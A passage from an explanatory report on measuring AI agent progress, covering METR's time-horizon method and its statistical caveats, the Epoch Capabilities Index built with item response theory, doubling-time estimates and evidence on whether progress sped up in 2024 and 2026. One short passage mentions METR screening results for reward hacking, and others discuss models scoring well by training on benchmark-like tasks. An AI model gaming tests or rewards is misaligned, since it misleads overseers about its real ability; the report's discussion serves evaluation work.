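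A mistake in METR's program had a similar effect. Until March 3, 2026, the program included a term that penalised steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less. The error had therefore exaggerated the newest generation's lead over its predecessors, although 20% is small compared with an interval of five to 66 hours.

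The human times add more uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Some of the tasks with the longest listed times probably have lengths that are too high by chance, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest agents. METR tried to correct for this by adding artificial noise to the times, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about seven hours and 40 minutes. METR puts little weight on that figure and says the right correction could be anywhere from nothing to a 60% cut.

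The average excludes the hours of people who give up on a task or get it wrong. This creates a bias in the other direction, because a long failed attempt suggests that the task takes even longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The 12-hour figure could therefore be too high or too low, and there is no agreed way to combine the two corrections.

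Comparisons between agents are more reliable than their individual horizons. All the agents attempt the same tasks, so if the suite contains easy eight-hour tasks, every agent's horizon goes up. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the trend across models than in any one model's horizon. Even so, a 10% or 20% lead over the previous best model means very little.

### Other curves through the same results

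The logistic curve is a modeling choice, and the simplest alternative assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work in the task. This is the p^t formula for independent steps, with minutes in place of steps. Under this assumption, every agent has a half-life. An agent that passes half of one-hour tasks passes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the constant-failure curve gives a success rate of 84% on a 15-minute task and 6% on a four-hour task. The logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 gives 77% and 23%. Both curves give 50% at one hour by construction, and they differ most on tasks well beyond the horizon, where there is the least data.

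The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the constant-failure account in 2025, and it fitted METR's early data well. Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that later analyses used a Weibull curve, a formula from the study of survival times that lets the chance of failure rise or fall during a task. For the best models, the fitted chance of failure fell as the task went on, and Ord concluded in 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate.

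Zhao shows that we can't tell from the curve whether an agent becomes more dependable the longer it works. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is 15 minutes on the hard half of the tasks and four hours on the easy half. It would pass about 45% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gave 45% at one hour would give only 4% at four hours, but this agent would pass 25%, because nearly all of its successes at that length come from the easy half. On a chart, the agent would appear to become more dependable the longer it worked, even though its failure rate stayed constant throughout each run.

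Repeated attempts at the same task contain more information. If the chance of failure is constant throughout a task, passing it twice is as hard as passing one task of twice the length. Zhao found that for five frontier models in METR's original dataset, passing a task twice was easier than passing one twice as long. This suggests that the chance of failure doesn't fall as the work goes on and may rise. But the result depends on several assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in the January 2026 data it also depends on how METR obtained the human times. Another explanation is that human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent.

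The choice of curve may not matter much to someone who only wants to rank agents. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both logistic and exponential curves to models' results on a set of mathematical programming problems. The rankings from the two curves agreed closely, and the horizons were of the same order of magnitude.

The exact hours are more sensitive to the fitting method. METR tried about a dozen alternatives on Opus 4.6's results, including simple running averages and curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Estimates of its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5, and estimates of its 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most alternatives gave recent models a shorter 50% horizon than the standard method does. In METR's tests, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the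 fitting, which suggests that fitting a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data instead and found that tasks taking humans between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, the relationship was close to the straight line that METR assumes. Their version predicted new results better than METR's.

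Raising an agent's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, was near the bottom of the easier range, so a modest improvement could move its successors a long way up the chart.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that their estimates of the models' underlying ability, rescaled to fit the chart, nearly matched METR's published horizons. METR's numbers may therefore measure relative ability well even where the conversion into minutes is inaccurate.

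### Objections and METR's answers

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, partly because the tasks are unrealistic. All are scored automatically, none involves other agents, and few punish mistakes or limit resources.

METR accepts the description. Kwa and colleagues listed these differences in METR's own paper and measured their effect. They checked the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate in real time, and gave each task one point per kind. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. But agents had improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, which is METR's main reason for trusting the trend.

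That answer rests on a comparison between fairly clean tasks and slightly messier ones. The average messiness score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The comparison therefore can't rule out a slower trend on the sort of work Witkin has in mind.

His other main complaint is that METR's human sample is "exceedingly small" and biased, and consists of the researchers' peers. This description is partly right. METR's staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks, and outside contractors did the rest. But most of the contractors had attended leading universities, and many tasks had only a few successful attempts.

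METR replies that the trend would hold despite considerable error in the human times. If everyone in the sample were twice as slow as the ideal expert, every horizon would be twice as long, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's would be unchanged. Because the tasks range from seconds to many hours, a factor of roughly 10,000, even an error that grows with task length would have only a limited effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, since no variation in the treatment of human times changed the trend's doubling time by as much as 10%. A systematic error of plausible size could still change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

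Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, pointed out a remaining weakness. Most of the long tasks have no timed attempts, so researchers estimate how long they take. If those estimates are consistently wrong, the error affects only the newest models and could make progress appear to speed up. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR's stronger contractors took on the harder tasks, but the public data can't test this. Witkin's criticism therefore weakens the individual horizons and claims about the most recent models more than it weakens the long-run trend.

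METR uses a 50% success rate because it is the easiest to measure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI progress, has objected to this bar, since few people would rely on a tool that fails half the time. METR says that a horizon of a given length does not mean users can hand over all shorter tasks, and that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. It also publishes the 80% horizon, which has grown at a similar rate.

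The agreement between the two trends is weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Better results on hard tasks can flatten that curve and so lower the 80% horizon. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% success at any length, so every 99% horizon would be zero.

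The formula still gives a 99% horizon, which is 18 seconds for the agent with a one-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 0.6. The constant-failure curve gives 52 seconds for the same 50% horizon. Neither figure was measured, but both suggest that a long 50% horizon guarantees little to a user who can't check the work.

Other critics worry that developers could inflate their models' time horizons, deliberately or not, by training on tasks like METR's. Because only a few tasks are near the limit of a frontier model's ability, improving on a handful of them can raise its horizon by hours.

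METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private and has checked whether models do suspiciously well on the public ones. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from the five machine-learning research problems, which are all public in the current suite. Opus 4.6 passed one of them every time, while Opus 4.5, its predecessor, always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the most likely explanation is that Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of problem and that a few tasks can strongly affect the result.

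METR also has reviewers look for reward hacking before it publishes a horizon. But keeping tasks secret only prevents models from memorising them. As METR acknowledges, developers can turn any task with an automatic check into a training exercise, and they train their models extensively on such exercises. A model can therefore become unusually good at METR's kind of task without having seen any of METR's own.

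### The longer tasks of November 2026

By early 2026, the best agents were passing so many tasks that METR needed longer ones (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). METR's last regular update to the old chart, in May, added an early version of Claude Mythos.

On November 20, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task set, TH2, extends the range well past the old limit of about 30 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the additions as tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones, along with more open-ended work that requires judgement.

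Timing skilled people was already one of the most expensive parts of the original study, and a single attempt at a task lasting several weeks would cost as much as dozens of attempts at an eight-hour one. Relying on estimates is therefore understandable, but it means the scale is based less on observed human work than it was originally. If estimates for the new tasks are about as accurate as the earlier ones, a task listed at 100 hours could easily take a person 25 hours or 400.

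Even with more accurate times, the relationship between human time and difficulty might not hold for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, writing a month before the update, saw no reason to expect it to, and thought there could be another flat stretch like the one between two and 30 minutes. A jump from 30 hours to 300 might then be much easier or much harder than the jump from three hours to 30.

For tasks that take months or years, it is also unclear what the human time refers to. People who work on a project for that long usually have colleagues and a manager who corrects them. The earlier suite had no tasks in which an agent consults a person as it works, so METR could not say whether an agent with a three-year horizon would match an employee who gets regular feedback for three years or one who gets none.

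## How can models that never took the same test be compared?

METR's method requires people to time the tasks, or at least estimate how long they take. Another approach uses existing benchmark scores, but old and new models rarely have informative scores on the same benchmark. Today's best models would all be close to the ceiling on MMLU, and GPT-4 would probably score about zero on Terminal-Bench 3.0, so neither test can show how far apart GPT-4 and today's best models are.

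Schools have the same problem when students take different exams. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, solves it by estimating student ability and question difficulty together. Students who answered questions from both exams provide the link between the exams.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted this method to language models. Their equation is:

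score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here m is a model, b is a benchmark, and score(m, b) is the predicted share of the benchmark that the model gets right. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. σ is the logistic function, which METR also uses, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise around that point. It is steep if the tasks are about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

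Ho and colleagues estimate difficulty from the models' scores, so unlike METR they don't need to know how long tasks take humans. Their equation also contains no release dates. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

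Standard item response theory uses a model's result on each question, but many benchmarks publish only averages, so Ho and colleagues used the averages. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the comparison.

### An example with three models

Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark, a new model took only a hard one, and a model released between them took both.

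| Model | Score on Easy | Score on Hard | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | – | −1 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New | – | 73% | 5 |

To keep the arithmetic short, let both slopes be 1 and Easy's difficulty be 0. The formula ln(s/(1 − s)) reverses σ, turning a score s into how far the model is above or below the benchmark. Old's 27% on Easy puts it one unit below Easy, at −1, and Middle's 88% puts it two units above, at 2. Middle's 12% on Hard puts Hard two units above Middle, at 4. New's 73% on Hard puts it one unit above Hard, at 5.

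New is therefore six units above Old, although they never took the same test. The equation predicts that Old would score 0.7% on Hard and New 99.3% on Easy, so giving each model the other's test would have revealed little.

The answer depends on the slopes, which a real analysis has to estimate. If Hard had a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 3, New's capability would be 3.5, and the gap between Old and New would shrink from 6 to 4.5. The four scores fit a slope of 1 or 2 equally well. A second linking model would help decide between them. If it scored 95% on Easy, it should score about 25% on Hard with a slope of 1, but about 50% with a slope of 2.

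Links are weakest when scores are near the floor or ceiling of a test. If Middle had scored 92% on Easy instead of 88%, the gap between Old and New would have grown by 0.45 units, whereas a four-point difference between 50% and 54% would have changed it by only 0.16. This problem is greatest for the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are.

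### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The zero point and unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty in the example wouldn't change any predicted score, because the differences between them would stay the same. Multiplying them all by ten and dividing the slopes by ten would also leave the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65.

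The research organisation Epoch AI, where several of the paper's authors work, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale was originally set by the freezing and boiling points of water. One unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points. That conversion puts GPT-4 at 125, close to its current ECI of 126, even though the index now uses more data and a different fitting method.

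Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Before fitting the equation, Epoch adjusts the scores for lucky guesses and known faults. On a four-option multiple-choice test, for example, it counts 25% as zero. Epoch found errors in 43% of the problems in the main part of the first version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics, so it counts a raw score of 40% there as about 70%. If a model has several results on the same benchmark, such as from runs with different amounts of reasoning, Epoch uses the best one.

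The paper's method produced a single best value for each model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian method that produces a range of plausible values instead. The published ECI is the average of that range and is reported with a 90% interval. To be included, a model needs at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models with only near-zero or near-perfect results.

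An ECI point can be converted only into an expected score on a particular benchmark, not into a fixed number of tasks or hours. Epoch's example compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Near the middle of the score range, one more ECI point raises the expected score by about two percentage points on WeirdML and about five on ARC-AGI. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

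WeirdML's shallow slope makes it a better link between generations. By the equation, a model with GPT-4's ECI should score about 18% on WeirdML and a model with Fable 5's about 80%, so both results would be informative. On ARC-AGI the same models should score about 2% and 97%, which would be less informative. But as the essay *A benchmark is a sensor* points out, a benchmark that covers a wide range of difficulty has few questions at any one level, so its results are noisier.

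These are some of the scores that Epoch AI had published by September 1, 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
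| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

The newest models in that data date from mid-August, so later leaders such as GPT-6 Astra are missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because Epoch fixes their values, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. GPT-4 is clearly far behind Fable 5, but the last three models in the table are too close together to rank.

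Epoch fits all the data together, so new results for other models can slightly shift an old model's ECI score even if nobody has retested that model.

To make their scale more concrete, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons. A linear fit of the logarithm of the horizon against capability explained 85% of the variation. Their formula predicts a horizon of just under four minutes for GPT-4, close to METR's figure, and about three hours for GPT-5, some 45 minutes more than METR's. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a gain of five ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. But Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the 59 benchmarks, so the two measures are no longer independent.

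### What one number hides

The equation assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but the equation still works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation.

Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests how well models work out where photographs were taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham in which general capability and a second factor explained most of the differences in benchmark scores. Burnham named the second factor "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

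Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. These scores keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index, but estimate each model's capability using only benchmarks from one field. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160.

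Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude scored higher in software and lower in mathematics than their general ECI, although the mathematics gap was less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 have almost the same general ECI, 150.0 and 149.6, but this doesn't mean they will perform equally well on a coding task.

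The separate scores can't show whether AI has improved faster at coding than at mathematics, because Epoch scales each score to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

The general index is an imprecise measure of agent ability because it combines agent benchmarks, such as *OSWorld 2.0* and Terminal-Bench 2.0, with chess puzzles, creative writing and old multiple-choice tests like MMLU. A model built mainly for agent work could have a modest ECI and still be very good at that work.

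Combining benchmarks doesn't remove their faults. Developers can choose which results to publish, so Epoch also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. It's harder to correct for developers training models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the index may understate how far behind they are.

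### Are equal steps equal gains?

Epoch describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) doubts that most benchmark scores can support such comparisons.

A typical benchmark is a "grab-bag" of tasks chosen by its makers. If many of the tasks are similarly difficult, a small gain in ability at that level produces a large jump in the score. Lizka's example is FrontierMath, which had 300 problems in its main set. A model that solves 60 more of them gains 20 percentage points, whether it has improved broadly at mathematics or learned a single skill that all 60 problems needed.

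Lizka is unsure whether combining many benchmarks helps, but leans towards no, because benchmark makers may share biases. For instance, they have a reason to write tasks that separate the models available at the time, which would stretch the scale around those models' level of ability. Twenty benchmarks that show the same trend might then amount to only about three independent pieces of evidence.

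Epoch's method deals with part of this objection by estimating a slope for each benchmark, so a jump on a steep benchmark counts for less than the same jump on a shallow one. But the equal steps come from the choice of equation and can't be checked against the scores. In the three-model example, Old, Middle and New had capabilities of −1, 2 and 5, so both gains were three units. Suppose someone relabelled every capability and difficulty x as eˣ and rewrote the equation to match. Every predicted score would stay the same, but the three models would be at about 0.4, 7.4 and 148, and the second gain would be about 20 times as large as the first.

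If every five-point gain on the ECI comes with a doubling of the time horizon, then steady progress on the ECI means exponential growth in the time horizon, measured in hours. Both descriptions are correct, but the claim that AI "gained as much this year as last year" is true on only one of the two scales.

Relabelling of this kind doesn't change the models' rank order. The ranking still depends on which benchmarks go into the index, and it means little when two models' intervals overlap as much as those of Fable 5 and Opus 5. Lizka adds that ranking can be unreliable even within one subject, since some models solve fewer of FrontierMath's easier problems than their rivals but more of the hardest.

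Time lags also remain meaningful, because they are measured in months. GPT-5 defined the 150 mark in August 2025, and the first model from a Chinese developer to pass it, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, came out in April 2026. The lag is eight months regardless of how much better a score of 150 is than 140.

Epoch says that the slope of an ECI trend has no meaning by itself, but that a change in the slope shows faster or slower progress. That holds if the zero point and unit are the only arbitrary parts of the scale. But a different scale, such as the exponential one, can make steady progress look like gradual acceleration.

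A sudden change in the pace of progress depends less on the choice of scale. If the pace doubles on a particular date, it still doubles there after any smooth relabelling, because the relabelling stretches the scale by the same factor just before and just after that date. The exception is a scale that bends sharply at that level of ability, perhaps because of the tasks that benchmark makers chose. In that case, developers who reached that level a year later should show the same bend a year later. A new training method could instead speed up several developers at about the same time, whatever level they had reached.

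## How fast have agents improved, and has the pace changed?

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best AI agents doubled about every seven months. It has grown faster since 2023, and METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. Most measures show progress speeding up from late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Whether it sped up again in 2026 is disputed, and much of the best evidence is confidential.

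### Doubling times

A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, which is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and about 10 for 3.6 months. The first three rows below come from METR's January 2026 revision of its task set, and the last comes from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues.

| Trend | Doubling time | Interval | Growth per year |
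|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, first task set | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6 times (3.1 to 4.8) |
| Since 2023, January 2026 task set | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9 times (4.8 to 10.6) |
| Since 2024, January 2026 task set | 89 days | – | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 2.1–4.9 months | 10 times (5.5 to 52) |

(METR rounds 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half.)

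Part of the change between the first two rows comes from the switch to a new task set. On the first task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The January set cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two sets measure slightly different things.

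The measured pace also depends on the starting date. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, had one of about five minutes. A trend that begins in 2024 leaves out most of this period of slow growth, so it is steeper than one that begins in 2023.

The November estimate of the doubling time is about 110 days, between the 89-day and 131-day trends. Its interval includes both of those but excludes the original trend's seven months. The update is therefore good evidence that growth is faster than the original trend, but weak evidence about whether it has sped up since 2024. The interval is also very wide for planning. Over a year, a ten-hour horizon would grow to 100 hours at the central estimate, 55 hours at the slow end and about 520 hours at the fast end.

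All these figures assume exponential growth. METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It rejects an S-shaped curve because the data show no slowdown from which to estimate where growth would level off. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but at very different levels.

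### From three minutes to more than 16 hours

These are METR's 50% horizons for some landmark models on the January 2026 task set:

| Model | Released | Horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes–3 hours 21 minutes |
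| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes–12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | No reliable upper limit |

The horizons for models up to Opus 4.5 date from January, before METR fixed the fitting error that had inflated recent models' results by up to 20%. GPT-5's shorter horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, quoted earlier, came from the first task set.

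From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years, doubling on average every four and a half months. Opus 4.6's interval is very wide, but the doubling time varies much less across it, from 5.4 months if the true horizon were five hours to 3.4 months if it were 66 hours.

Over shorter periods, noise can easily look like acceleration. Opus 4.6's horizon was almost twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier. But GPT-5.2's horizon of six and a half hours lies inside Opus 4.6's interval. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in those months could have been real or a statistical artefact.

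METR doesn't measure every leading model. Its chart had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours and 18 minutes, lower than its estimates for Opus 4.6 and the early Mythos. Someone who looked only at the last few measurements might think progress had stopped.

### Two hundred hours by July 2027?

If the trend in the November update continues, agents will reach a horizon of 200 hours, or about five weeks of full-time human work, in July 2027. This date, from Kinniment and colleagues, is a naive extrapolation that doesn't account for what might change the trend.

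If the trend doubles every 3.6 months, counting back from July 2027 puts it at about 43 hours in mid-November 2026. From there, it would reach 200 hours in April 2027 at the fast end of the interval and in October at the slow end. The real uncertainty is larger because the starting level is also uncertain.

The revised version of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), similarly projected that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The newer extrapolation has agents reaching a longer horizon at least a year sooner, so these dates can move a lot when the measured growth rate changes.

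In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy and technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such extrapolations greatly overstate the length of research tasks that agents can complete at work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where he finds that time horizons on real tasks have grown more slowly. An agent could therefore reach the 200-hour mark on METR's tasks and still fall well short of it in an office.

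### The break in 2024

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up when reasoning models arrived. According to Epoch AI, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by about six points a year, while the best score among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Reasoning models also started from a higher level. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, compared with 132.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best non-reasoning model.

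Epoch's rough rule is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, six points a year implies a doubling every ten months, and 14 points a year implies one every 4.3 months. The second figure matches METR's 131 days. But the rule was derived from METR's horizons, so the match shows that the two measures are consistent but doesn't confirm either.

A chart with a bend in it isn't proof of a change, since a flexible enough curve can fit almost any set of points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested how well different curves predict results they haven't been fitted to. It used four measures of progress:

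- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. They included a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early models only and checked its predictions for the following months, mainly the next six. It then added one more model to the early group and repeated the test.

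On the first three measures, the two separate lines predicted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

The result held up when Epoch prepared the data in other ways. One version filled in values for the days between releases, so that a company couldn't appear to progress faster just by releasing models more often. But several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. It is therefore unclear whether the pace has been steady since 2024, as two straight lines imply, or has kept rising, as a hyperbola implies.

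The three measures that agree also overlap, so they shouldn't be counted as three independent results against WeirdML. Problems from FrontierMath enter both the ECI and the mathematics index, and the ECI now includes METR's horizons. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under those limits. WeirdML could also have missed a break in the trend, since it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

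The pace changed in 2024, at least for work with checkable answers. There is much less evidence of a change for other work.

### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

The strongest evidence for a second acceleration concerns a single company, Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked there with internal data, including results from unreleased models, records of computing power and interviews with employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's November 5 report.

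METR found that, on Anthropic's own benchmark index, the company's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast, but possibly as little as 1.3 times or as much as three times. It warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth in the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

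METR says that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement about data that even METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret.

Part of the finding can be checked against Epoch's public scores, though. Anthropic's best ECI score rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. It then rose about 22 points a year, reaching 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is 1.7 times as fast, the same figure Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't released.

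Much of the speed-up among public models depends on the last one, Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, scored 157.7, and a comparison ending there would give a speed-up of only 1.3. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos, a model family closely related to Fable 5, and otherwise no change of pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule this reading out. He has a good case if their scores are right, but outsiders can't properly examine those scores.

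Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, offers another explanation for Anthropic's jump, which is that the company had been behind on the ECI and may have caught up. In September 2025, Sonnet 4.5 was about three points below GPT-5. If Anthropic had started level with GPT-5 and still reached the same final score, its pace would have been about 18 points a year, 1.4 times its earlier pace. Catching up could therefore account for nearly half of the speed-up in the public scores, but not all of it.

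Other companies report less of a change. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But in an interview that The News International reported on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true, since AI help might only keep progress at its old rate if new advances are getting harder to find.

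On OpenAI's own version of Epoch's index, the leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year since late 2024 on Epoch's, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, but the different periods and versions of the index could account for some of the difference.

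Whether the whole industry appears to have sped up also depends heavily on the date used to divide the earlier period from the later one. On Epoch's public scores, the best reasoning model gained 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5, which shows no acceleration. If the dividing line moves two months later, to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, the two rates become 12.8 and 18.2, and progress appears to have sped up by 40%. The rates change because GPT-5 Pro was barely better than GPT-5, so the later dividing line puts those two slow months in the earlier period. METR also used October 2025 as its dividing line.

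"Twice as fast" also assumes that every point on an index represents the same amount of improvement. No measure of AI ability can guarantee this, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues. But uneven points would affect all the leading companies as they passed through the same range, and DeepMind's and OpenAI's figures show no doubling of pace.

Anthropic's rate of progress probably increased to between 1.3 and 2 times its earlier level. The industry's rate looks unlikely to have doubled on the public evidence, though most of that evidence stops in the summer of 2026 and so misses GPT-6 Astra and the other models released since. METR's November doubling time doesn't settle the question, because its interval ranges from slightly slower growth than the 131-day trend to growth twice as fast.

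### What could explain the faster pace

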